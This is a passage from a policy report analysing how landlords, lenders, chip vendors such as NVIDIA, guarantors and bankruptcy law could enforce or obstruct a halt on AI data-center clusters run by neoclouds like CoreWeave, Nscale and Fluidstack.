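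Enforcing a halt through lenders is difficult because, as with leased chips, a neocloud that obeys the order becomes more likely to default, while one that defies it can keep paying. Unless defying the order itself breaches the loan, lenders gain remedies against the neocloud that complied.

### Why lenders prefer chips that keep earning

Lenders recover the most when someone keeps paying to use the chips. Selling them recovers less, especially in a halt. If the lenders funded 71% of the hardware's cost, a sale on the first day would repay them in full only if prices had fallen by less than about 29%. A general halt would leave every neocloud with idle chips and few buyers, so prices could easily fall further. If the halt was short, lenders would do better by waiting than by selling immediately. The May agreement spreads the chips' cost over six years, and on that basis they lose only 1.4%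 of their original value for each month they sit idle.

Lenders to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly negotiated the right to take over its Colossus cluster and rent it to others if xAI defaulted. This right would help a halt only if the lenders agreed to leave the cluster idle.

The record so far suggests that CoreWeave's lenders would rather renegotiate than enforce. CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025) concerns a 2024 loan led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar. CoreWeave and its lenders amended that loan five times in about 16 months, and the December 2024 amendment included a "Limited Waiver", meaning that the lenders gave up some of their rights for a time. On 31 December 2025, the parties to another loan signed CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026). These amendments show that the lenders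 can reach agreement without seizing anything, but they don't prove that lenders would be as flexible in a long halt, because amendments can tighten terms as well as relax them and CoreWeave was growing quickly throughout this period.

#### When a lender might want a stop

Continued operation could sometimes cost lenders more than a pause. The clearest case is a government that punishes anyone who finances a prohibited cluster. A bank would readily give up a few months of interest to avoid risking a large fine or its access to the dollar payment system. Lenders would also accept a pause if the government could confiscate the chips of operators that disobeyed, because they would otherwise risk losing both their income and their collateral.

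Insurance could have a similar effect. CoreWeave's subsidiary must insure the equipment and name the collateral agent as the first to receive any payout. If insurers withdrew cover from clusters that ignored a halt, the subsidiary would be in breach, and failing to restore the cover within 30 days would be an event of default. Few lenders would knowingly leave the equipment uninsured, because a fire in a data hall could destroy billions of dollars of collateral.

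A lender might also fear a collapse in the value of all AI hardware. If a serious accident seemed likely and would lead to a permanent ban, a short halt could protect the chips' long-term value. This argument is strongest for a large bank with loans to many AI companies. A fund that holds a small piece of one loan has more reason to keep collecting interest and let others act. A majority of lenders is also unlikely to agree on such a forecast within days, since AI researchers disagree about it.

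Even lenders who wanted a stop would mostly have to pressure the borrower into it. Their best opportunity comes when a borrower needs a waiver. If CoreWeave's subsidiary had missed the reserve requirement, a majority of lenders could agree not to enforce it as long as the subsidiary stopped specified workloads and let an inspector confirm this. Lenders often attach conditions to waivers, and this one would need no new law. But it would work only on a borrower that was already in trouble.

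### Lenders to small operators

A small operator's lender may be able to act much faster. At roughly $31,000 each, the 770 or so chips at a 2 MW site would cost about $24 million, and a lender that funded the same 71% would provide $17 million. A loan that small is likely to come from one bank or specialist fund, which could decide to enforce it in an afternoon without organizing a vote. The lender would probably also have written the contract, so its cure periods may well be shorter than CoreWeave's.

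Public records can help an authority find such a lender. In the United States, a lender normally protects its claim on equipment by filing a financing statement with a state office. The statement names the borrower and the lender and describes the collateral. Anyone can search these filings by the borrower's name, so an authority that already knew of a small neocloud could often identify its lender the same day. The filings would be less useful for discovering unknown neoclouds, because many describe the collateral only as "all assets", and an operator that bought its servers with cash would not appear in them.

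The lender may know little about what its borrower is doing. Even CoreWeave's May lenders get information rather slowly. They receive the racks' serial numbers within 60 days of each draw, a construction report every month and an operating report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The operating report covering a halt from January 1 to January 30 might not arrive until April 30. The lenders' agent may inspect the property, but CoreWeave's subsidiary pays for only one visit a year unless there is an event of default.

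A small operator's lender could ask for much more, such as a live feed from the software that monitors the servers. The feed would show whether the chips were still in the building, how much power they were drawing and how heavily they were being used. During a complete shutdown, the lender could use it to detect cheating within minutes. But the lender couldn't use it to tell a prohibited model from a permitted one if both kept the chips busy.

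Remote shutdown is also technically possible. Most servers contain a small management controller that lets an administrator switch them off remotely. A lender with the right password could stop an entire cluster this way, within the same legal limits that apply to a lessor. But anyone who stole the password from the lender could also stop the cluster. It might be more acceptable to give the password to a trustee, who could use it only when both the lender and a named authority agreed.

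## What chip vendors can withdraw

NVIDIA designed most neoclouds' chips and writes the software that runs them, so it might seem able to switch them off remotely. It is also the one upstream party that nearly all neoclouds share, whereas a landlord can act only against its own tenants and a lender only against its own borrowers. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, NVIDIA earned $47.5 billion from a group of customers that includes AI clouds, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

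By the time a cluster is running, though, NVIDIA has already delivered most of what the neocloud needs from it.

### What a running cluster still needs

NVIDIA supplies four things besides the chips. The table is based on license terms and technical documents that NVIDIA published up to the mid-2020s and sometimes revises.

| What NVIDIA supplies | What ends on termination | When a running cluster would notice | Open-source replacement |
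|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and basic software | The legal right to use them | Not until it needs a new version | Partial |
| Paid enterprise licenses | The right to use the paid software | Within about a day for some virtual machines; otherwise perhaps never | Good for most functions |
| Updates and support | Fixes, advice and access to engineers | Weeks to months | Only for the open parts |
| Online services such as attestation | Access to NVIDIA's servers | At the next check, if the customer requires one | Partial; still relies on NVIDIA's certificates |

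#### Drivers and basic software

A driver lets a server's operating system control the chip. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, works on top of the driver, and most AI software for NVIDIA chips depends on CUDA. Both are free to download under license. NVIDIA's standard driver license ends automatically if the user breaks its terms. NVIDIA can terminate the CUDA license if the user hasn't fixed a breach within 30 days of being notified, but a 30-day halt would be over by then.

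The CUDA license has two other grounds for termination that don't require a breach. NVIDIA can end the license if it decides to stop providing CUDA in a country, or if it decides that continued use is no longer commercially viable. These grounds are broader than any in CoreWeave's lease or loans, and as written they might let NVIDIA support even a voluntary halt. After termination, the user must stop using the software and destroy its copies.

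But the driver loads from the server's own disk and doesn't contact NVIDIA for permission, so the chips would keep working just as well if NVIDIA terminated every license at Ellendale. NVIDIA would have to sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement and seek an injunction, which American judges don't grant automatically. CoreWeave would probably give in before a judge ruled, because its lenders, shareholders and large customers would worry about unlicensed software, but a small operator with few assets and a hidden site might not.

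NVIDIA might also terminate the wrong company's license. On bare-metal servers, the customer often installs CUDA and may install the driver too. In those cases, terminating CoreWeave's license would leave the customer's license in force.

If NVIDIA withdrew its software, operators would have a partial substitute. In 2022 NVIDIA released the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel under open-source licenses, and it can't withdraw that code from users who follow the license terms. But the chips' firmware and CUDA's main libraries remain closed. Volunteers have written other drivers for NVIDIA chips, mainly for graphics, but these can't replace CUDA on a large AI cluster.

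#### Enterprise licenses, repairs and online checks

NVIDIA AI Enterprise is a paid bundle of tested software and support, with a list price of about $4,500 per GPU per year in the mid-2020s. When the subscription ends, the customer loses the right to use the software, but most of it keeps working. The main exception is software that divides a GPU among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine gets a temporary license from a license server, normally for a day, and loses performance or functions if it can't renew. This technical cut-off doesn't affect bare-metal servers, which are what most large customers buy. If the neocloud runs its own license server, the licenses may also last until the subscription ends. Open-source programs can replace most of the rest of the bundle, such as the tools for scheduling jobs and serving models.

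Withdrawing support takes longer to have an effect. Meta reported in 2024 that a cluster of 16,384 NVIDIA H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, and that GPU problems caused more than half of them. That is between four and five GPU problems a day. A neocloud's staff can fix many of these by restarting a server or swapping in a spare, but without replacements from the vendor they would eventually run out of spares, and the cluster would gradually shrink. Without the vendor's updates, its security flaws would also go unpatched.

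Attestation is a remote check that a chip is genuine and correctly configured. Customers mainly use it for confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps their data hidden from the neocloud. NVIDIA has released checking software as open source, but proving that a chip is genuine still requires NVIDIA's certificates. If NVIDIA stopped answering these checks, it would affect the most careful customers first. A hospital's security software might not start new jobs, for example, while a developer that had never used attestation would notice nothing.

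NVIDIA may soon control another online service that small operators use. According to secwatch.observer, it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. NVIDIA could then stop distributing a prohibited model there, but it couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

### The ban on consumer cards in data centers

NVIDIA has already tried to restrict data centers through a software license. In late 2017 it changed the license for its GeForce and Titan graphics card drivers to forbid data-center use, except for blockchain processing. Universities and small hosting companies had been using these cards for AI because they cost far less than NVIDIA's data-center chips. NVIDIA said that it had not designed the cards to run around the clock in crowded racks, and that it didn't intend to prohibit research use below data-center scale. Critics thought it was protecting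 sales of its more expensive chips.

The Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet reportedly withdrew its GeForce-based servers, but years later, online marketplaces such as Vast.ai and RunPod were still renting out GeForce cards from many small suppliers. NVIDIA is not publicly known to have sued any hosting company to enforce the ban in its license. This suggests that a license term alone mostly restrains companies with a reputation to protect. A more determined vendor might still succeed, since NVIDIA may not have thought such lawsuits worth the trouble.

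### Kill switches and monitoring

NVIDIA denies having any remote means of stopping its chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its August 2025 statement, argues that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip designed to allow government access, in which researchers soon found serious weaknesses. It also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

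NVIDIA had a commercial reason to make that statement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had just summoned the company's executives over possible tracking features in its H20 chips, and that NVIDIA published the statement in both English and Chinese. But the denial is probably true, because NVIDIA (2026) repeated it in a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, where a false statement could lead to investor lawsuits. In the same report, NVIDIA states that it has no physical control of its products after sale.

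The security argument is strong against a single secret switch that would work on millions of chips, because anyone who stole the key could shut down hospitals as well as AI developers. It is weaker if the operator knows about the switch and several parties must approve its use. NVIDIA accepts optional software features that the user controls, so a neocloud could agree to install shutdown software without contradicting NVIDIA's position. However, the neocloud could also remove that software later.

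#### A limit on one kind of computation

NVIDIA has restricted a particular workload before. To keep cards available for gamers, it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card in February 2021 with a limiter that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the mining speed. A month later NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners had found ways to restore full speed on most cards with such limits.

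Ethereum mining was fairly easy to target because it repeated one known calculation. Prohibited and permitted AI models would be much harder to distinguish on a chip because they use largely the same operations. NVIDIA also didn't restrict cards it had already sold. A similar limit on AI chips would take years to spread through the world's data centers, unless operators agreed to install it on their existing machines.

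#### Monitoring and location software

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced monitoring software that data-center operators can choose to install. It reports power use, temperature, configuration and how heavily each GPU is used, but it can't change a chip's settings. Reuters reported the same month that NVIDIA had built an optional feature that estimates which country a chip is in, starting with its Blackwell generation.

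The location estimate relies on how long a chip takes to exchange messages with NVIDIA's servers. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 km of the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because congestion or deliberate delay can make a nearby chip seem distant.

Both tools could help an inspector verify a complete shutdown, but only if the operator cooperates. Neither tool identifies which model is running, and nor does the live feed a lender might ask for.

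#### The Chip Security Act

Some members of Congress want to make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. The bill would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, require sellers to report diverted chips, and have officials study further security features. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes an earlier idea from one lawmaker that combined location checks with "boot restrictions" that could stop a chip from starting.

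The bill had apparently not become law by late August 2026, since NVIDIA still described compulsory tracking and throttling as something the government might impose. NVIDIA warned that such features could disable GPUs after unauthorized use or relocation, create vulnerabilities and reduce demand. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

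As introduced, the bill would do little to help enforce an AI halt on American neoclouds. It targets smuggling, so it covers exported chips, and it requires a location check but not a way to stop the chip. It could still make later controls easier to add, because a chip whose location is regularly verified already has a secure link to someone outside the data center.

### What happened in Russia

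Western technology companies' departure from Russia is a fairly good guide to what a vendor can achieve by withdrawing. Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and many others suspended new sales within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. NVIDIA stopped shipments in March and announced in October that it would close its Russian operations.

After vendors withdrew from Russia, software that customers had already installed on their own computers mostly kept working. Users lost official support, and some lost easy access to downloads. In June 2022 people in Russia couldn't download Windows from Microsoft's website, but Microsoft and Intel had restored many downloads by early 2023. The Russian government also considered lifting penalties for unlicensed use of departed companies' software, which would have made terminated licenses hard to enforce in Russian courts.

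Cloud software was easier to cut off because it runs on the vendor's own machines, but the companies still moved slowly. Microsoft told Russian businesses that they would lose access to dozens of its cloud products in March 2024, when a European Union ban on supplying certain business software took full effect. That was two years after the invasion of Ukraine, and many customers had already moved their data or found a Russian replacement.

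NVIDIA's departure from Russia similarly did not stop companies there from training AI. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, and the state-controlled bank Sber had both built supercomputers from NVIDIA's A100 chips before the war, and both launched new language models in 2023. They may have obtained more chips through other countries, so the new models don't show exactly how well the old clusters kept working.

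A remote lock did work on farm machinery stolen in Ukraine. In 2022 Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of John Deere equipment from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that the thieves couldn't start the machines because someone had locked them remotely. The lock worked even though the dealer's legal rights were no use in Chechnya.

### Future chips, stakes and contracts

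NVIDIA has more power over a neocloud's growth than over its existing machines. Its newest system, Vera Rubin, was shipping to CoreWeave, Nebius and three hyperscalers by November 2026, and demand exceeded supply. Kindig (2026), in *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius*, argues that early access to new chips is central to what CoreWeave and Nebius sell. CoreWeave says it has put new chips into service as little as two weeks after they arrived. A neocloud that got new chips later than its rivals could quickly lose customers to them. CoreWeave has a large backlog of contracts, so it would take a threat to its supply very seriously.

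The threat would work less well on small operators. NVIDIA classes AI clouds as indirect customers, which buy through companies such as server makers and distributors. To cut off a small neocloud, NVIDIA might need Dell and every reseller to refuse the neocloud's orders. NVIDIA would also have to consider competition regulators in the United States, the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea, which have sent it broad requests for information. Refusing to supply a customer is easier to defend when a government has asked for it.

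NVIDIA also owns stakes in neoclouds. By late July 2026 it had made $99 billion of equity investments across its ecosystem and promised another $25 billion. These included $2 billion each in CoreWeave and Nebius in 2026. At Nscale, it held about 6% of the preferred shares, according to Measured AI. These stakes give NVIDIA access to managers and perhaps some influence over them, but not the right to order a shutdown. If NVIDIA sold its shares in protest, the chips would keep running.

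#### Renting chips back

NVIDIA rents some of its own chips back from neoclouds. One agreement, with an initial value of $6.3 billion, requires it to buy, until April 2032, whatever capacity CoreWeave can't sell to others. Measured AI describes two more agreements with Lambda, for 18,000 GPUs and $1.5 billion in total. NVIDIA wouldn't need anyone's permission to stop its own work on any chips it uses this way, but it couldn't stop other customers' work.

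NVIDIA expanded the idea in 2026 through new agreements with selected AI clouds. The neocloud buys NVIDIA hardware, and NVIDIA promises to rent the capacity, usually for six years. These promises totaled $36 billion by late July. The neocloud can stop serving NVIDIA whenever it finds a customer who pays more, so it has more freedom to leave than NVIDIA does. The agreements might even protect the neocloud during a halt if they require NVIDIA to keep paying for idle machines, but this is unclear from the published summary.

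#### The guarantee in Ward County

NVIDIA has also promised to pay some neoclouds' rent if they default. NVIDIA put its maximum exposure on these guarantees at $3.5 billion, and The State of AI reports that $712 million in escrow backed them. The best-known example is Nscale's lease in Ward County, Texas, where the landlord is the former bitcoin miner Ionic Digital. NVIDIA bought $60 million of warrants, which are rights to buy Nscale shares, and in return guaranteed up to $860.3 million of the first five years' rent. Quartr's *Ionic Digital (IOND) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) confirms the guarantee's length and approximate limit.

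Nscale's rent is $65 per kilowatt per month, or about $15.2 million a month for the original 234 MW, so NVIDIA's guarantee would cover almost 57 months of rent. If a halt left Nscale unable to pay, Ionic could collect from NVIDIA and would have less reason to evict Nscale. The guarantee therefore makes the site more likely to survive a halt and gives NVIDIA a reason to want the halt to be short.

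Once NVIDIA has guaranteed a neocloud's lease, it can't easily threaten to withdraw the guarantee. It made that promise to the landlord, who has borrowed money or spent it on construction because of the guarantee. Withdrawing it would punish the landlord for the tenant's conduct, and would probably breach the contract. NVIDIA's best opportunity to set conditions is before it signs. Google is in much the same position with the Fluidstack leases it has guaranteed.

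#### The $500 billion financing platforms

The largest commitments are still under negotiation. On August 10, 2026, NVIDIA announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Gillespie (2026) reports that the deals will use computing hardware as collateral for new debt. The six firms will decide for themselves which projects to fund. *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion* (Babu and Binnie, 2026) reports that NVIDIA may choose to support part of a project's value, up to $125 billion in total.

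When the partnerships were announced, the partners had signed only memorandums of understanding. According to a Brookfield release, the partnerships still depended on final agreements. Two weeks later, NVIDIA warned investors that these might never be signed. If they are, NVIDIA will be able to decide project by project whether to add its support. It could then refuse to support any neocloud that wouldn't promise to obey a halt. The neocloud might still borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, as many do now.

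### Does NVIDIA's support depend on conduct?

No published term makes NVIDIA's support depend on whether a company obeys an AI halt or on what it computes, and public descriptions of the Nscale guarantee mention no such condition. The best evidence of what NVIDIA requires in return for a guarantee comes from a much larger deal, which has the fullest text available. In August 2026, NVIDIA agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at a campus in Pike County, Ohio. This isn't a neocloud lease, because the landlord is an affiliate of the developer SB Energy and the tenant is an affiliate of OpenAI.

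NVIDIA asked for exclusivity, so the site must use its designs for computing hardware for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* stresses how valuable this exclusivity is, because OpenAI also has large commitments to chips from AMD and Broadcom. The landlord and tenant also can't amend their main agreements without NVIDIA's written consent. NVIDIA can evidently obtain long-lasting promises about how a site operates, and here it used that power to protect its sales.

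The guarantee pays out on financial failure. If OpenAI's affiliate becomes insolvent, or misses payments and the landlord intends to end the lease, NVIDIA can take over the lease, have the landlord look for another tenant or a buyer, or let the lease end. It can also postpone the decision for up to a year while it pays certain costs. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* adds that OpenAI must repay whatever NVIDIA pays out.

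If NVIDIA took over the lease, it would become the tenant and could leave its machines switched off. This is the clearest way any published contract could give NVIDIA control of an AI site. But NVIDIA could take over the lease only after a default, and the first guarantee won't take effect before 2028.

NVIDIA redacted three of the events that end the Ohio guarantee, and a separate letter agreement with an unnamed company is unpublished. Either the redacted text or the letter could contain a condition about conduct. NVIDIA's public explanation, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, discusses revenue, credit and exclusive use of its hardware, which makes a hidden halt condition unlikely.

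### AMD and Google

AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, would have even less to withdraw. Most of ROCm, its equivalent of CUDA, is open source, and its basic driver is part of the Linux kernel. AMD can't revoke these open-source licenses from users who comply with them, although its chips still need closed firmware. AMD does have some commercial influence. According to Futurum Group, OpenAI has agreed to deploy 6 GW of AMD's GPUs in a partnership that gives OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares. But AMD offered those shares to win a large customer, so the deal is little evidence that it could dictate OpenAI's behavior.

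Google's power to halt work on its TPU chips depends on where the chips are. In its own data centers, Google is the vendor, the operator and often the landlord, so it can stop a customer's work by cutting off their account. At Fluidstack's sites, which Google doesn't run, it still supplies the closed software library that connects AI programs to the chips, though much of the software above that library is open source. No public document shows whether Google can disable TPUs in a building that someone else operates.

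## Rights that keep the machines running

A neocloud, its customers and their guarantors also have rights they can use to keep a cluster running when an upstream party wants it stopped. Bankruptcy law gives the neocloud an additional right.

| Right | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disturbance agreement | The tenant | Keeps the lease alive if the landlord's lender forecloses |
| Step-in right | A customer, guarantor or lender | Lets the holder take the tenant's place, often after a chance to fix the default |
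| Injunction | Usually the tenant, if a judge agrees | Orders the landlord to leave the power on or restore it |
| Damages | The tenant | Make a wrongful cut-off expensive, but don't restore the power |
| Automatic stay | A company that files for bankruptcy | Freezes most enforcement against the company and its property |

These rights are strongest when a landlord or lender acts on its own initiative. A valid government order would override most of them, though their holders could still cause delay.

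### When the landlord's lender forecloses

Landlords borrow against their buildings, and a lender that forecloses can often cancel any lease signed after its mortgage. A tenant with thousands of servers in the building can't accept that risk. In a non-disturbance agreement, the lender promises to honor the lease if it takes over the building, as long as the tenant isn't in default. In return, the tenant promises to treat the new owner as its landlord.

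Data-center leases commonly provide for such agreements. Temple Green Data and Rhodium's *Amended and Restated Datacenter Lease* (2022), for a bitcoin-mining site in Texas, has one section on non-disturbance and another that protects anyone who lends against the tenant's lease. It also defines "Applicable Laws" in almost the same words as CoreWeave's lease at Ellendale, so the clause that could make obeying a halt order a tenant's duty under the lease is probably common too.

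Non-disturbance agreements would prevent a government from enforcing a halt by persuading a bank to foreclose on an uncooperative landlord, because the bank would take over the landlord's promises to its neocloud tenant along with the building. But a neocloud that defied a binding order until its cure period ran out would be in default and lose this protection.

Some sites need several such agreements. At Abernathy, Texas, Aligned owns the land and leases it to FS AB LLC, which sublets the data center to Fluidstack. If FS AB lost its land lease, Fluidstack could lose the building through no fault of its own. According to TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), Fluidstack may then take over FS AB's position, and Google may do so if Fluidstack doesn't.

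### How Google can replace Fluidstack

Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent through recognition agreements, in which the landlord accepts that a third party has rights over the tenant's lease. Under the Abernathy form, the landlord must notify Google in writing before trying to end the lease because of anything Fluidstack has done. Google can then fix the problem itself. For unpaid rent, Google has 15 days to say it will pay and 30 days from receiving a correct invoice to do so.

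A longer process begins if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or its missed payments become an event of default. If that happened on March 1, 2027, and every step took the maximum time, the dates would be:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The landlord notifies Google, and they start looking for a new tenant |
| May 30 | The 90-day search ends; if it has failed, Google owes the rent for those 90 days |
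| June 29 | Google's 30 days to check the default and make its choice run out |
| July 14 | If Google chose to take the lease, it is now the tenant, even if nobody has signed the transfer |

Google can pay a termination fee and let the landlord end the lease, or it can pay Fluidstack's overdue rent and become the tenant. During the first six years, it must take the lease if the installed equipment could draw at least half of the site's agreed power. If Fluidstack is behind on rent but not insolvent, Google can postpone the choice for as long as it keeps paying.

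Defying a halt order would be a different kind of default, since Fluidstack might still be paying its rent. The landlord would have to give Google at least 30 days' notice before ending the lease, and the landlord and Google would then conduct the same 90-day search. Google could then choose whether to take the lease. A landlord that wanted to evict Fluidstack for ignoring a halt might therefore have to wait about four months after the cure period.

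If Google took over, it would have to obey the law from then on, but it wouldn't be responsible for Fluidstack's earlier violation. The agreement mainly restricts the landlord's right to end the lease and leaves the landlord's other remedies in place. If Fluidstack's sublease lets the landlord suspend power, Google's rights wouldn't prevent that.

TeraWulf's form also lets Fluidstack customers whose contracts require at least 160 MW keep access for up to 12 months, on terms they agree with Google. Google receives immediate notice of any late payment and may request two independent audits of the landlord a year, so it should learn of problems well before a regulator does.

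Cipher, Fluidstack and Google's *Recognition Agreement* (2025), for a site in Mitchell County, Texas, has nearly identical terms. Google had agreed to a similar guarantee a month earlier at Lake Mariner in New York, where Fluidstack is leasing more than 200 MW from TeraWulf, another former bitcoin miner. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports that unnamed "providers" at Lake Mariner are also allowed to fix Fluidstack's defaults and, in some circumstances, take over its leases. Their agreements cover property used in the buildings, so they may own equipment there. If an authority tried to remove Fluidstack from Lake Mariner, several companies might be entitled to replace it.

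#### Why the replacement is usually stronger

Guarantors and customers ask for these rights because they lose the most if a site stops running. Google would owe rent for an idle building, and a large customer would have to find scarce capacity elsewhere. The landlord and its lenders benefit too, since a richer tenant takes over the payments.

The replacement must also be able to run the cluster. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, argues that a cluster's value depends on how well it works and on whether the team that knows its quirks is still there. Since large clusters have GPU faults every day, a new tenant would need skilled staff at once. Google could send its own engineers, but an investment fund would have to hire another operator.

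A change of tenant has mixed effects on an AI halt. An order that named only Fluidstack wouldn't automatically bind Google, so the authority might need a second order. But Google is easy to find, has a lot to lose and would probably obey a valid order more readily than a struggling startup, though it could also afford to challenge the order in court for years.

### Microsoft's reported right at Ward County

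Microsoft, the largest customer at Nscale's site in Ward County, Texas, has a similar right, according to Measured AI. It may take over Nscale's lease within 30 days if Nscale becomes insolvent, whereas at Abernathy the search for a new tenant alone can take 90 days.

Ionic Digital's *Form S-1* (2026), the landlord's registration statement for its stock-market listing, confirms that Nscale gave Microsoft an option on additional power at the site, starting in the second half of 2027. Ionic also warns investors that its revenue from Ward County could suffer if Nscale failed to perform and Ionic couldn't quickly replace it or collect on guarantees. The account of the step-in right comes from Measured AI's report, so the right's exact trigger and conditions remain uncertain.

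Ionic would have a strong reason to welcome Microsoft. The Energy Mag's *Ionic Revenue Rises 31% as AI Leasing Replaces Bitcoin Mining* reports that leasing data-center infrastructure brought in 90% of Ionic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Nscale is its only tenant in that business.

If Nscale became insolvent, NVIDIA's rent guarantee might keep both the payments and the computing going. A change of tenant would help stop the machines only if the insolvency resulted from a halt order that also bound Microsoft.

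### Injunctions and damages

A tenant that loses power can ask for a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that a judge may grant within a day. A preliminary injunction can then last until trial. In federal court, the tenant generally must show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer harm that money can't repair, that its hardship outweighs the landlord's, and that an injunction serves the public interest. State courts use similar tests.

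CoreWeave would have a good case for an injunction restoring power if its landlord had cut it off to support a voluntary halt. Its lease promises uninterrupted use, and limits on the damages CoreWeave can claim would help it argue that money isn't an adequate remedy. The case would be considerably weaker if the government had ordered the halt. Few judges would make a landlord supply electricity for work that the law prohibited, although a neocloud might persuade a judge to have power restored while the court decided whether the government's order was valid.

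The prospect of damages deters landlords from stopping a tenant's machines. Contracts often limit damages, especially in retail colocation, but state law can add to them. Texas law generally forbids a commercial landlord to interrupt electricity that the tenant buys directly from a utility, except for repairs, construction or an emergency. A landlord that breaks this rule can owe the tenant's actual losses, legal costs and at least one month's rent, which is about $15.2 million at Ward County. However, a lease can override the rule, so a landlord with enough bargaining power can negotiate an exception.

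### The automatic stay

An American company that files for bankruptcy usually chooses Chapter 11, which lets it stay in business while it reorganizes. Filing triggers the automatic stay, which freezes lawsuits, debt collection and repossession without a judge's approval. The stay also bars creditors from taking control of the company's property, including its rights under leases and contracts. A neocloud could prepare the papers as soon as it received a default notice and file them electronically before the cure period ended.

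The stay would stop a landlord from evicting the neocloud, a lessor from removing or disabling its chips, and a lender from seizing them. Any of these creditors can ask the court to lift the stay, for example because the chips are losing value and nobody is compensating the lender. The court will often let the neocloud keep the chips if it pays for that loss. Utilities can ask for deposits but can't immediately disconnect a bankrupt customer over old bills. Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy* warns that a court might therefore make a power supplier keep serving a data center with too little security for payment.

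A bankrupt neocloud normally has 120 days to decide whether to keep a data-center lease, and the court can add 90 more. It must pay the rent due in the meantime. If it occupies the space under a license instead, it can usually put off the decision until the court approves its reorganization plan. A chip lessor with a true lease is generally entitled to full rent from 60 days after the bankruptcy filing, while a lender whose loan is merely called a lease may receive only enough to cover the chips' falling value.

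The stay also complicates step-in rights. Bankruptcy law generally prevents a contract from taking away a company's rights merely because it is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. If Nscale's subsidiary filed in the United States, Microsoft might have to wait for the court, or for the subsidiary to give up the lease, before stepping in. Google could face the same delay with Fluidstack. In either case, the original operator would probably stay in charge while its customers and guarantors paid to keep the machines on.

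Bankruptcy protection has two limits that could help an upstream party. Each company has to file separately, so a filing by CoreWeave wouldn't automatically protect its borrowing subsidiaries. And creditors who acted before the filing may not have to reverse their actions immediately. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the city did not violate the stay's ban on taking control of a bankrupt person's property by merely keeping cars it had already impounded. A lessor that removed chips the day before a neocloud filed could probably keep them for a while. A landlord might use the same argument to keep the power off in a hall it had already shut down.

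If a small operator obeys a halt, the stay could even make the halt more effective. While the operator waited for permission to restart, the stay would prevent a lessor from repossessing the chips and leasing them abroad.

#### The exception for governments

The stay doesn't stop a government from using its "police and regulatory power" to protect public health, safety and welfare. Courts ask whether an action serves that purpose or mainly protects the government's financial interest. On the first day of a neocloud's bankruptcy, an agency could therefore order it to stop running a prohibited model and ask a court to enforce the order. The agency could also seek a fine, but would have to wait alongside the other creditors to collect it.

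This exception gives the government no new powers, so a halt would still need to be authorized by another law. The bankruptcy court can still issue a specific injunction against a regulator, but it would need a much better reason than the neocloud's wish to keep earning money.

Private companies can't rely on the exception to justify their own enforcement. A landlord that cut off a bankrupt tenant because it believed the tenant was breaking the law would risk contempt. A landlord acting on a government order could argue that it was only carrying out the government's decision. A cautious landlord would still ask the bankruptcy court to confirm this, which might take several days in an emergency. An order addressed to both the landlord and the neocloud would leave less room for argument.

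When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it extended the exception to organizations that exercise authority under that treaty. Congress could do the same for inspectors under a treaty to halt AI, who would otherwise have to act through a government. The exception would not cover an industry body that declared a voluntary halt.

### What happened when bitcoin miners were cut off

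Bitcoin miners in 2022 depended on other companies much as neoclouds do. Many borrowed against their machines and kept them in someone else's building. When the price of bitcoin fell and electricity became more expensive, hosts and lenders began to enforce their rights. Court papers and company filings show how three of these disputes ended.

#### Core Scientific and Celsius

Core Scientific, now CoreWeave's landlord at Denton, ran mining machines for the crypto lender Celsius. Celsius filed for bankruptcy in July 2022 and refused to pay higher electricity charges, which it said the hosting contract didn't allow. In September it asked the New York bankruptcy court to hold Core in contempt for violating the automatic stay, accusing Core of adding improper charges and threatening to end the contract. Core kept supplying power while the unpaid bills grew to about $7.8 million.

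Core got out of the contract only by filing for bankruptcy itself, in Texas in December 2022, which gave it the right to reject contracts that were losing money. Celsius agreed to the shutdown at a hearing on January 3, 2023, and Core could then switch off more than 37,000 machines. That was 14 weeks after Celsius had gone to court over the stay. During those weeks, Core had full physical control of the power but kept supplying it to Celsius, which wouldn't pay the full bill.

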